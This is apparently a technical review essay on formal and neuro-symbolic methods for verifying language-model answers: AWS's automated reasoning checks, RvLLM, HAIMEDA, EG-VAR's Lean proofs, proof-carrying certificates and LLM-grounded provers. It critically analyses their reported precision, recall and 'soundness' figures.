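The premises don't specify whether she buys credits, so the rules allow a situation in which she gets in and another in which she doesn't. The chatbot's "No" is therefore consistent with the premises but not entailed by them. An and colleagues gave the same policy and answer to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both calculated $35.75 correctly and approved the answer. They dismissed the credits because using them would reduce the discount,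 without calculating what the visit would cost with them.

The solver's result still depends on how the language model formalized the policy. An and colleagues take "final expense" to mean the money the visitor spends, including the price of the credits. The wording also allows the tax to apply to the fee of $38.125 instead, in which case the visit would cost $35.94 with 15 credits and the chatbot would be right. Even in the published example, the variable `finalAdmissionFee` holds a pre-tax value ($38.125) in one of the solver's situations and an after-tax value ($35.75) in the other.

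### What 99% "soundness" means

To measure ARc's accuracy, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers are often correct only under certain conditions. They created wrong answers by altering the correct ones. Removing a necessary condition made an answer Satisfiable, reversing it made it Invalid, and merging contradictory conditions made it Impossible. The resulting dataset, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct answers and 186 others (112 Invalid, 56 Satisfiable, 4 Impossible, and 14 for questions that the documents do not answer). They ran each of the 563 items three times with policy models that nobody had vetted, which gave 1,689 decisions.

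With the strictest setting, which requires all three translations to agree, the results were as follows.

| | Accepted as Valid | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

An and colleagues calculate several measures from these counts:

- "Soundness" is the share of all decisions that are not false acceptances: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.
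- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 169/179 = 94.4%.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that ARc accepts: 169/1,131 = 14.9%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (169 + 548)/1,689, or just over 42.4%.

In logic, soundness allows no exceptions, but An and colleagues use the word for a rate. Their rate counts every answer that ARc withheld as a success, so a checker that accepted nothing would score 100%. One that accepted everything would still score 67%, because only 558 of the 1,689 decisions concerned answers that it should have withheld.

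ARc can accept wrong answers even though its solver is logically sound, because the rules may misrepresent the document or the formula may misrepresent the answer. Such errors presumably explain most or all of the ten false acceptances.

An and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. But for someone reading an answer marked Valid, precision is the relevant number, and about one in 18 accepted answers was wrong. This estimate is rough because each item ran three times, so the ten false acceptances may come from as few as four items.

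In August 2025, AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and it repeated the claim in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement defines accuracy or identifies a test. In An and colleagues' main experiment, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses and its accuracy was 42.4%, and of the four measures listed above, only "soundness" was near 99%.

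### Solvers and language-model judges

A simpler check, which uses no formal logic, is to give a language model the policy document, the question and the answer, and have it judge whether the answer is correct. An and colleagues compared ARc with several such judges, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the single judges. They also tested other methods, including SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses from a model and measures how well they agree.

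| Method | Correct answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | "Soundness" | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
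| One judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 54.6% |
| One judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| *LINC* | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% |

Only ARc and *LINC* reached An and colleagues' target of 99% "soundness". *LINC* failed to produce a formula in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 5 for ARc in its strictest setting.

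The judge with extended thinking (time to reason before it answers) accepted almost four times as many correct answers as ARc. Its precision was only 1.7 points lower, and chance could explain that difference because there were so few false acceptances. If a program kept a random 27% of this judge's acceptances, about 169 correct answers and 13 wrong ones would remain. The recall would match ARc's and the "soundness" would be 99.2%, above the target, even though the program would have no information about which answers were wrong.

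Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using just one, cut ARc's false acceptances from 27 to 10, but it also greatly reduced recall, cutting correct acceptances from 317 to 169. Removing the same share of acceptances at random would have left about 14 false ones, so the extra translations did somewhat better than chance at catching errors. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

An and colleagues also gave the extracted rules to three language-model judges in place of the document. The judges' precision rose from 92.1% to 93.5%, and their recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. Some of ARc's caution may therefore come from the rules, since the judges also became more cautious when they used the rules without a solver.

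ARc's clearer advantage over a good judge is that a person can inspect the reasons for its verdict, since these results don't show that a solver makes acceptance much more reliable. The judges in the park example gave fluent explanations for a wrong conclusion, and a reader would have had to redo the arithmetic to notice the error. ARc shows the formula, the rules and, when the answer doesn't follow from the rules, a situation in which the answer is false.

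An and colleagues point out that real models may make different mistakes from the ones they created by altering conditions. Their altered version of ConditionalQA is not public, so it is hard for anyone outside AWS to repeat the comparison.

### What human vetting adds

The unvetted rules may be one reason for ARc's low recall. In a smaller study, An and colleagues formalized the refund policy of the airline Ryanair and then had a person spend several hours correcting the formalized rules. They tested both versions on 62 statements and answers, 44 of them correct. The unvetted version accepted 11 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. The vetted version accepted 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, which raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5%.

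Recall improved substantially, but the test set contained only 18 wrong answers, too few to show that false acceptances had become rare. About a third of the tests were held out; the people who revised the rules could have seen the rest, so the vetted version had an advantage on those.

The verdict Impossible proved useful for finding faulty rules. In one test, a passenger asks about a refund after the airline denied her boarding, and the answer says that she is eligible. This is correct. But the language model had formalized two passages of the policy as separate rules:

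- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, she is not eligible.
- If the airline denied her boarding, she is eligible.

Her flight operated, she did not travel, and the airline denied her boarding. The formalized rules therefore make her both eligible and ineligible, so ARc reports that the premises are impossible. The policy states the general rule near the beginning and lists the exceptions later. A human reader understands that the exceptions take priority, but the formalization did not include this priority.

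Other problems came from ambiguities in the document itself. It allows a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who travelled anyway. It also covers a death before the day of travel but leaves unclear what happens if someone dies on that day. Only the airline can decide what it meant, and until it does, no one can know whether a translation of these passages is faithful.

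### Rules that experts write themselves

ARc lets a language model write the rules and people correct them. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, give the first of these tasks to people as well. In their system, RvLLM, an expert writes rules in a small language named ESL (Expert Specification Language). A specification consists of predicates, which are statements with a blank to fill in, and rules that connect them. One of Singapore's railway regulations, for example, becomes:

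- InRailway(x): person x is somewhere on railway premises
- ChewGum(x): person x chews gum or tries to
- Rule: if InRailway(x), then not ChewGum(x)

A language model reads the text being checked, lists the people and objects in it, and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown for each of them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Alex is chewing gum on a crowded train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. The model records that both people are on railway premises and that Alex chews gum. It marks chewing gum as unknown for the stranger, because RvLLM does not treat a statement as false just for being absent from the text.

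A program then applies the rules by forward chaining. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all true, records the conclusion as true, and repeats this until it finds nothing new or reaches a contradiction. Here the rule gives "Alex does not chew gum", which contradicts the record, so the program reports an inconsistency, which in this case is a breach of the regulation. The same rule gives "the stranger does not chew gum", but because the rule is a prohibition, this is only what the law requires, and the stranger may be breaking it too.

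When forward chaining produces a new statement, RvLLM can ask the original model whether it is true. In Zhang and colleagues' example, GPT-4.1 nano had claimed that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. The specification contained the algebraic rule that if x > y and z > 0, then x × z > y × z. RvLLM chose 10 for z, derived 151.2 > 152, and asked the model, "Is 151.2 greater than 152?" The model answered no, which contradicted its earlier claim. RvLLM found the error by showing that the two answers could not both be right, without comparing the numbers itself, so a model that repeated its mistake consistently would pass the check.

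Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on three tasks. For the railway regulations, a researcher spent three days translating 31 of the 53 regulations into ESL. The test had 304 short scenarios, 280 with a violation and 24 without. Zhang and colleagues counted a violation as detected if either the language model alone or RvLLM reported it. The table shows four of the thirteen models.

| Model | Violations detected, alone | With RvLLM | Safe scenarios passed, alone | With RvLLM |
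|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |

Detection rose by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points across all thirteen models. Under this way of counting, a second detector can only add reports, so detection cannot fall and the share of safe scenarios passed cannot rise. The effect on false alarms is hard to judge because there are only about two dozen safe scenarios, and a single one changes the rate by more than 4 points. The table does not compare these gains with those from a simpler second detector, such as asking the same model again.

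In the number task, each model compared 100 pairs of numbers like 15.2 and 15.12. Across all the models, RvLLM detected 118 wrong answers, missed 4, and raised 14 false alarms. These totals leave out 104 cases in which the language model could not turn the text into usable predicates, including all 100 for the smallest Qwen model. An ordinary program can compare two decimals directly, so this experiment mainly demonstrates the method.

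The hardest task used 40 questions on inequalities from school-leaving examinations. Zhang and colleagues wrote three specifications, for errors in factorization, interval analysis, and the treatment of endpoints. They concentrated on the questions that the models had answered incorrectly. RvLLM detected 45 of 144 wrong solutions (31%) across all the models, and its best rate for a single model was 12 of 23 (52.2%). Most of the errors it missed were of kinds that no specification covered. It found 45 of the 61 errors that the specifications covered.

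These figures come from runs in which DeepSeek-V3 read the solutions and filled in the predicates. When the smaller Qwen 2.5 (32B) did this instead, RvLLM found only 23 of the 144 errors with the same rules. So even with careful rules written by an expert, the results still depended on a language model's reading of the text.

Zhang and colleagues name two limits of their system. ESL cannot express more complex knowledge, and the system draws inferences only by forward chaining. ESL's rules apply to every person or object of a kind, so it has no direct way to require that at least one exists, as in "some member of staff must be on the platform". Forward chaining cannot reason by cases. Suppose one rule requires adults to carry a ticket and another requires everyone who isn't an adult to carry one. If a passenger's age is unknown, the program can't apply either rule, so it never concludes that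 the passenger needs a ticket. An SMT solver would, because the passenger needs a ticket in every situation where both rules hold.

### Logic for the form, similarity for the prose

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) of the University of Bamberg test HAIMEDA, a system in which logic checks only part of the material. They built it with a German expert witness who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. His reports contain confidential data that he may not send to an outside service, so the whole system runs on his own hardware. It uses a small language model that they trained further on 899 past reports from his field.

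Before the model writes anything, a logical check decides whether it has enough information. To describe the damage, for example, it needs one of two combinations:

- the type of device, its serial number and its category
- its category, a description of the damage and the party involved

If the serial number is missing, the second combination can still be complete. If neither combination is complete, the system doesn't generate the text. This check works on a form with known fields, so no prose has to be translated first.

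After the model writes a section, HAIMEDA compares it with the source material. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers by exact pattern matching. It accepts 03.11.2024 as another way of writing 2024-11-03, but flags the identifier BF-1HTJO if the source has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. It checks whole sentences by calculating five measures of similarity to the source, such as shared words and closeness of meaning, and combining them into a score. A high score is evidence that the source supports the sentence, but not proof, because a sentence with one false detail can be very similar to the true one.

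Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors in the text and removed necessary information, with 100 test runs for each component.

| What the component checks | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input, by logic | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers, by patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases, by rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Sentences, by similarity | 72% | 65% |

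The checks caught every error only in the form, where the requirements were explicit and the data already had a fixed structure. Even exact comparison missed 17% of the invented dates, numbers and identifiers. A pattern has to find an identifier in the text before the check can compare it, and Sigloch and Benzmüller note that their results depend on how many forms the patterns cover.

The tests included correct statements, but the published results give no false-alarm rate, so HAIMEDA's precision and recall cannot be compared with ARc's. The trial in actual work covered only six reports, three that the expert completed with the system and three without it. Reports took 30% less time on average with the system. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long.

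## Can a type checker make every accepted claim rest on a source?

HAIMEDA looks for errors in existing text. A stricter system accepts a claim only if it comes with a proof that starts from a value in a named source. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes such a system, EG-VAR, which answers questions about tables and uses the proof assistant Lean to check the proofs.

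A model can look up data and still contradict it if nothing forces its answer to follow from that data. In one test, Ren altered a table so that Egypt had a population of 12, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether Egypt or Yemen had more people. The model looked up both cells, received 12 and 25,252,000, and answered "Egypt" in all three attempts.

### Tools, lifts and the kernel

EG-VAR has four parts, and its guarantees depend on all of them except the language model.

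| Part | What it does | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | look up cells and compute sums, counts, averages and maxima | yes |
| Lifts | connect stored values to statements about the world | yes, after an audit |
| Lean's kernel | accepts or rejects each proof | yes |
| Language model | chooses the tool calls and the answer, and writes the proof | no |

A tool returns an attested fact, such as "the cell in row 7 under 'name' contains 'cleopatra'". This fact is about text in a file, but the user wants to know about craters. A lift is a rule, written for one particular table, that derives a statement about the world from facts about cells. One lift for the crater table relies on the assumption that the "name" column identifies the crater in each row.

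Lean accepts the lifts as axioms, without proof. They contain someone's interpretation of the table, so anyone who wants to know the assumptions behind a verified answer has to read them. A table of country populations needed 63 lifts, mostly one for each combination of a column and an operation such as a sum or an average. If a table has no lift for a kind of claim, the model can't construct a proof and the system abstains.

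In EG-VAR's Lean library, "evidence for statement w" is a type with four grades: verified, supported, plausible and speculative. A proof can lower the grade of a piece of evidence but never raise it. Only one rule, `mkVerified`, creates evidence of the highest grade, and it requires an attestation from a tool. Only the program that runs the tools can produce attestations, so a language model cannot create verified evidence by writing a proof alone.

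### A question about craters

Ren follows the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?" through the whole system. Its formal version, slightly simplified, is a type:

```
Σ (e : String) (v : Value),
    Evidence Verified (ArgmaxWhere "diameter (km)" all e v)
```

Σ denotes a dependent sum, a type whose members have several components, where the type of a later component can depend on an earlier one. A member of this type consists of a name e, a value v, and verified evidence that e has the largest diameter and that this diameter is v. Answering the question means constructing a member. The model chooses the name and the value, and these choices determine what the evidence has to show.

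1. The model asks a tool for the row with the largest diameter, along with the name in that row.
2. The tool searches the table and returns "cleopatra" and 78, with an attestation.
3. The attestation provides two facts about the table: a certain row has the largest value in the column "diameter (km)", which is 78, and the same row has "cleopatra" under "name".
4. The lift turns these facts into verified evidence that Cleopatra has the largest diameter.
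5. The model writes a proof that fills the blanks with "cleopatra" and 78 and uses the lift to supply the evidence. Lean accepts the proof, and the program takes the first component, "cleopatra", as the answer.

If the model wrote a different name in the first blank, its proof would need evidence about that crater, but the lift supplies evidence only about the crater in the attested cell, so Lean would reject the proof. The system would return the error message to the model, let it try again, and abstain after a fixed number of steps.

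Ren describes this as a table of lunar craters, but the Moon has many craters wider than 78 km. The proof establishes which crater is the largest in the table, which is presumably what the question meant. But the formal statement doesn't mention the table, so someone who read it as a statement about the Moon would believe something false.

Other questions need several attested facts. For one, the model must find how many more executions, in person and in effigy, the Spanish Inquisition's records show for Córdoba than for Valencia. The model makes four tool calls, which return 17 and 19 for Córdoba and 2 and 0 for Valencia. The type has five blanks, four for these numbers and one for the answer. It requires evidence for each number and a proof that the answer equals (17 + 19) − (2 + 0), so the only answer that fits is 34.

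### What the two theorems guarantee

Ren proves two theorems about the answers that EG-VAR marks as verified:

- **No unsupported answers.** Every observation that the proof relies on comes from a tool call that really took place and appears in the log. Anything else the proof assumes belongs to EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms or the lifts for that table.
- **No deductive errors.** Every step of the proof follows from those assumptions by Lean's rules.

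The theorem about deductive errors adds little to what Lean does for any proof. The theorem about support needs more than Lean, because anyone who writes a Lean file can add axioms to it. They can also put the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, and the file will still compile, with a warning.

EG-VAR has two defences against this. The program inserts the model's text only at certain points in the file, mainly the goal and the body of the proof. A separate script then lists every axiom the finished proof depends on and rejects the proof if it finds `sorry` or an axiom not on a whitelist.

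The theorem about support assumes that the file meets the whitelist's conditions, and Ren gives two accounts of when the script checks this. The main text describes an audit that anyone can run afterwards, while an appendix describes a system that publishes an answer as verified only if both Lean and the script accept it. Under the first account, an answer could be labelled verified before anyone had checked that the file meets those conditions.

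The whitelist also matters because the program can write tool results into the file directly as axioms, and a proof can combine these with lifts without using `mkVerified`. The guarantee therefore depends more on controlling who adds axioms than on the single rule. The Córdoba proof does its arithmetic with `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. In standard Lean this adds an axiom that is missing from the published whitelist, so a strict audit would presumably flag the proof even though 34 is correct.

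Both theorems assume the correctness of the kernel, EG-VAR's library of about 1,000 lines, the lifts, and the Python program that runs the tools and assembles the Lean file. Ren's proof covers the Python program by listing every line of its code that writes an axiom, but no machine has checked this part of the proof.

Neither theorem shows that the formal goal means what the question means, that the lifts interpret the table correctly, or that the table is right. Ren acknowledges these limits. The advantage of the design is that each of these assumptions is written down. Another person can recheck a verified answer from the Lean file, the library and the lifts without running the language model again. *KAPPA* (2026), a Lean-based checker for proofs in statistics papers, similarly turns each cited or unproved result into a named hypothesis of the theorem and lists these hypotheses for a person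 to check.

In ordinary logic, contradictory premises entail every claim. EG-VAR also avoids this problem, because its statements about the world are a separate kind of object from Lean's own propositions. It can hold evidence that Egypt has 12 inhabitants and evidence that it has 85 million without making everything provable. Ren treats this as a feature of the implementation and does not state it as a theorem.

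### Results when the goal is supplied

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a public set of questions about tables. In the main test, the formal goals and the lifts were prepared in advance, so the model only had to choose tool calls and write proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions with each method.

| Method | Correct answers (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 |
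| All tools | 113 |
| Only the tools selected for that table | 114 |
| The selected tools with a formal goal, lifts and proofs (EG-VAR) | 120 |

EG-VAR's advantage over the same model with the same tools comes from six questions. One was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The plain model gave a time of day, 08:36, but the reference answer was a date, 27 November 1954. The formal goal specified the column "date", so EG-VAR could not make this mistake. On another question, the plain model counted 40 people with a number above 1,500, but the correct count was 14. Here the goal specified both the filter and the operation.

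The supplied goal therefore already contains much of the interpretation of the question, whereas the plain model had only the English sentence. A fairer comparison would also give the plain model the formal goal, without requiring a proof. The test didn't include this comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from proof checking. When discussing the question about times, Ren concedes that proof checking alone does not explain the difference.

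The reference goals and lifts also came from language models. Claude Sonnet drafted each entry, GPT-5.4 criticised it, and Lean checked its types. Ren reviewed acceptance rates and recurring faults but did not edit individual entries, so an "audited" lift in these tests is mostly one that a second model approved.

The same pipeline selected questions that it classified as unambiguous, but at least one of them, the question about times, was ambiguous. People often ask ambiguous questions in ordinary use, and a score of 120 out of 120 on a set meant to exclude them doesn't measure how well EG-VAR would handle them. Most of the questions were also simple, and 105 needed only one piece of evidence.

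The perfect score is hard to reconcile with a question from this test that an appendix describes. EG-VAR abstained on it because the table had no suitable lift, while the plain model happened to give the right answer.

### Tables that contradict the model's memory

For a second test, Ren overwrote one or two cells in each table so that they contradicted facts a model would have learned in training. Extreme changes altered a value by a factor of ten or more. Subtle ones altered it by between 10% and 25%, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, which put it below Monte Rosa at 4,634. Each set had 20 questions that compared two entries. The table shows how many answers agreed with the altered data.

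| Method | Extreme, Sonnet 4.6 | Extreme, Haiku 4.5 | Subtle, Sonnet 4.6 | Subtle, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Tools | 16 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Haiku, the weaker model, always followed the table once it had tools, so EG-VAR could not improve on it. Sonnet relied on its memory more often. But its four failures on the extreme changes all concerned country populations, and its two failures on the subtle ones concerned Egypt and Yemen, and the economies of Madrid and Berlin. These are few cases to generalise from.

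Ren had predicted in writing that the extreme changes would mislead the model with tools on at least three of the five topics, but they misled it on only one. Ren says this failed prediction prompted the test with subtle changes. In a separate pilot, adding "According to the table below" to the question corrected some of Sonnet's answers, but not the one about Egypt and Yemen.

An answer can agree with a table and still be false. Egypt has more people than Yemen, so Sonnet's answer was true and the answer that EG-VAR verified was false. The test counts EG-VAR's answer as a success because it measures whether answers follow the source. That is usually the right standard for questions about things like a company's own accounts, where the model's memory is little help, but not if someone has corrupted the file.

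### When the model writes the goal

In real use, nobody supplies a formal goal for each question, so Ren ran the 120 questions again with goals written by a language model. The lifts still came from the earlier pipeline. Ren gives percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of questions.

| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, matches the reference answer | 101 | 105 |
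| Verified, differs because the question is ambiguous | 5 | 5 |
| Verified, differs because the benchmark is faulty | 2 | 2 |
| Verified, differs because the formal goal is wrong | 4 | 2 |
| Abstained after Lean rejected the proofs | 3 | 6 |
| Gave up before reaching a proof | 5 | 0 |

The headline error rates are 3.3% for Sonnet (4 wrong goals out of 120) and 1.7% for Opus (2 out of 120). Among Sonnet's verified answers, the rate is 3.6% (4 of 112), and it rises to 8.0% if the user did not intend the model's readings of the five ambiguous questions.

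Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had written a wrong goal or given up, so the 1.7% figure for Opus is based on the assumption that it would have repeated Sonnet's results on the other 111.

The plain model, Sonnet with the same tools but no proofs, matched 114 of the reference answers and missed 6. Under EG-VAR, where Sonnet had to supply proofs and write its own formal goals, it matched 101, gave 11 different answers and left 8 questions unanswered. Excluding ambiguous and faulty questions, EG-VAR made four errors and the plain model made at most five. These results give little reason to think that requiring a proof made wrong answers rarer once the model had to write the goal.

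The same misreading seems to have occurred with and without a proof. The question was how many more total goals a league's top-scoring forward had than its top-scoring midfielder. The plain model answered 6 instead of 7. When the model wrote the formal goal, it chose the column "league goals" instead of "total goals", and EG-VAR returned 6 with a valid proof. The proof at least makes the mistake easier to find, because the wrong column's name is visible in the formal goal.

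Ren expects the effort of writing lifts to fall over time, because someone audits a table once and the system then reuses its lifts for every later question. The main test can't confirm this because it has 120 tables with one question each. All the tests also used single tables, so it is unknown how EG-VAR would perform when it has to find the right source first or when two sources disagree.

### Recording contradiction as well as support

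Most sources are prose, and a simple lookup can't determine whether a paragraph supports a claim. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil of Ascendr, Inc., 2026) leaves this judgement to a language model and uses Lean to check the calculations that follow. The system produces a certificate, a Lean record of the scores, the resulting decision and proofs that the decision follows from the scores.

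A language model splits an answer into claims and weights each by importance. A second model then compares every claim with every retrieved passage and produces three scores that add up to 1, for how far the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. For each claim, the system keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score from any passage. Two thresholds then determine the claim's status.

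| | Highest contradiction score is low | Highest contradiction score is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest support score is high** | Supported | Contested |
| **Highest support score is low** | Unknown | Contradicted |

The four values come from the logician Nuel Belnap, who in the 1970s described how a computer should reason with incomplete and conflicting information. Koomullil illustrates them with an invented medical answer, using a support threshold of 0.70 and a contradiction threshold of 0.50.

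| Claim | Weight | Support | Contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| Recommended drug | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
| How often to take it | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
| No allergy to the drug | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
| Follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

The supported claims have a weight of 6 out of 8, or 75%. A system that measured only support would report 75% whether the patient's records contradicted the allergy claim or didn't mention allergies. Recording contradictions separately shows that claims with 18.75% of the weight conflict with the evidence.

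The system releases an answer only if the share of supported claims is high enough and the combined share of contradicted and contested claims is low enough. If the operator sets the limit for contradictions to zero, this answer stays blocked. Koomullil also describes a way to release only the claims that pass.

Lean checks that the scores for each passage add up to 1, that the system picked the highest ones, that each status matches the thresholds, and that the totals are correct. Koomullil derives a lemma from these checks that if the system releases an answer, the share of contradicted and contested claims is within the limit. The proof is short because the certificate's definition of a released answer already includes this condition.

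The lemma assumes that the model scored the passages correctly and that the list of claims represents the answer faithfully. The certificate lists both assumptions as axioms. Koomullil distinguishes "computational verification", which shows that a stated specification holds for given inputs, from "semantic verification", which would show that a diagnosis is correct. The certificates are meant to provide only computational verification.

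This link to the source is weaker than EG-VAR's. A table lookup either returns the cell's contents or has a bug that someone can find. A support score of 0.88 is a model's estimate of how well a paragraph supports a claim, and Lean would still accept the certificate if the score should have been 0.10. Because the system keeps the highest score from any passage, one misread passage is enough to make a claim look supported.

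### The HotpotQA pilot

Koomullil tested the method on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, after planting contradictions in the material. The method caught 100% of the contradictions and blocked 6.4% of the answers it should have released. A comparison method measured the similarity between a claim and a passage using numerical representations of their text. To catch every contradiction, it had to block at least 26.6% of the answers it should have released.

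Similarity is a weak baseline for this task because, as with HAIMEDA's sentence check, a false sentence can be very similar to the true one. In another of Koomullil's experiments, changes to the meaning of short questions moved their numerical representation further than harmless paraphrases did in only 20% to 30% of cases. A language-model judge, which did well in An and colleagues' comparison with ARc, would have been a stronger baseline.

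Koomullil also registered hypotheses in advance but revised them over several versions, rewriting two after measurements showed that the data could not satisfy the original wording. The published figures come from a rerun under the fifth version, and all six of its hypotheses passed. Koomullil discloses these changes, but they still weaken the evidence, because a researcher who has already seen some results can choose hypotheses that are likely to pass.

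The 100% figure measures how well the scoring model recognised planted contradictions, since Lean only checked the arithmetic. An ordinary program applying the same thresholds to the same scores would have made the same decisions. An auditor can later use the certificate to confirm that the system followed its rules, without having to trust the company that ran it.

Planted contradictions are also a favourable test because, by construction, some passage conflicts with the claim. An invented detail that no passage mentions would be labelled "unknown", and the system blocks an answer for that reason only if the share of supported claims falls below its own threshold.

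### When the model supplies the facts

EG-VAR takes its basic facts from a table, and Koomullil's certificates take them from a model's reading of a document. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) take them from a model's memory in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, which extends a method they first published in 2025. Their prover queries a language model to check whether a basic statement such as "Valium is a sedative" is true.

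It asks two separate questions, whether the model can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The two replies give four possible results, again following Belnap:

- verified and not refuted: the statement counts as true
- refuted and not verified: the statement counts as false
- both verified and refuted: the model contradicts itself
- neither verified nor refuted: the model doesn't know

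The larger models in the experiments gave contradictory replies about roughly 30% of the statements, both verifying and refuting them. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about Valium does not affect conclusions about aspirin. The system also stores each reply, because a statement must keep the same value throughout a derivation.

Allen and colleagues prove that this method preserves the soundness of the logic. If the prover derives a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion is true under every assignment of truth values that a language model could supply and that makes the premises true. This follows because the prover was already sound for every interpretation, meaning every assignment of truth values to the basic statements, and a stored list of a model's replies is one such assignment.

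The theorem shows only that the reasoning adds no errors to any in the model's replies. It would hold even if the values came from coin tosses. Allen and colleagues say that their theorems do not concern the quality of the values, and that wrong values lead to unsound conclusions, as wrong facts in any other database would.

They tested the quality of the values with six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged answers to 400 difficult science questions and 400 short factual questions. Half of the answers were correct. The measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both true and false answers and has a maximum of 1. The table gives averages for the three larger models.

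| Questions | Macro-F1, one true-or-false question | Macro-F1, two questions | Share with a definite verdict, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |

Across all six models, asking two questions raised macro-F1 by 0.062 and lowered the share of definite verdicts by 45.6 percentage points. The scores cover different sets of answers, because the two-question method leaves out every answer on which it abstained. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing difficult cases. Many of the definite verdicts were still wrong, and a prover would treat each wrong verdict as a fact.

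The model's memory can still help check written sources. Allen and colleagues wrote a small database about medicines with 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately made some of the rules wrong. One stated that benzodiazepines, the class of drugs that includes Valium, are not addictive. The prover derived 712 further statements, including "Valium is not addictive", and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts between the rules and the model's replies, many of which came from the false rules.

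EG-VAR has no such second check. It verified the answer "Yemen" because its design prevents the model's memory from overriding the table, even when the memory is right. A system that compared the two could have flagged Egypt's population of 12 as suspicious. But it would also raise false alarms whenever the table was correct and the model's memory was out of date, and it could not tell from the conflict alone which was wrong.

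## Can the steps of a model's reasoning be checked as a proof?

Most of EG-VAR's proofs need only one piece of evidence from a table. Language models often write much longer step-by-step arguments, called chains of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought can contain a false step even when the final answer is right, so anyone who wants to rely on the argument has to check every step. Several systems try to do this automatically.

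### What a checkable step needs

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, define a reasoning step as a text that asserts a conclusion on the basis of some assumptions. In formal notation, the premises stand to the left of the symbol ⊢ and the conclusion to the right:

a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c

The checker also needs a criterion for which inferences are permitted. It can require every step to use a rule from a fixed list, or accept any step that a solver or prover can derive.

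The following invented chain works out what an employer owes an employee who is leaving.

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is entitled to 25 days of leave | premise |
| 2 | She has taken 13 days | premise |
| 3 | 25 days − 13 days = 12 days left | subtraction, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The employer pays €150 per unused day | premise |
| 5 | 12 days × €150 per day = €1,800 | multiplication, from lines 3 and 4 |

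If proofs are programs, each rule is a function with a type. Subtraction takes two numbers with the same unit and returns a number with that unit. The multiplication in line 5 takes a number of days and a price per day, and returns an amount of money. Small changes to the chain have different effects:

- Without line 4, the multiplication has no price per day to work with, so line 5 is a type error.
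- If line 2 gives the leave taken in hours, line 3 subtracts hours from days, which is also a type error.
- If line 2 says 16 days because a clerk made a mistake, the chain concludes that the employer owes €1,350. Every line has the right type, and the checker accepts it.
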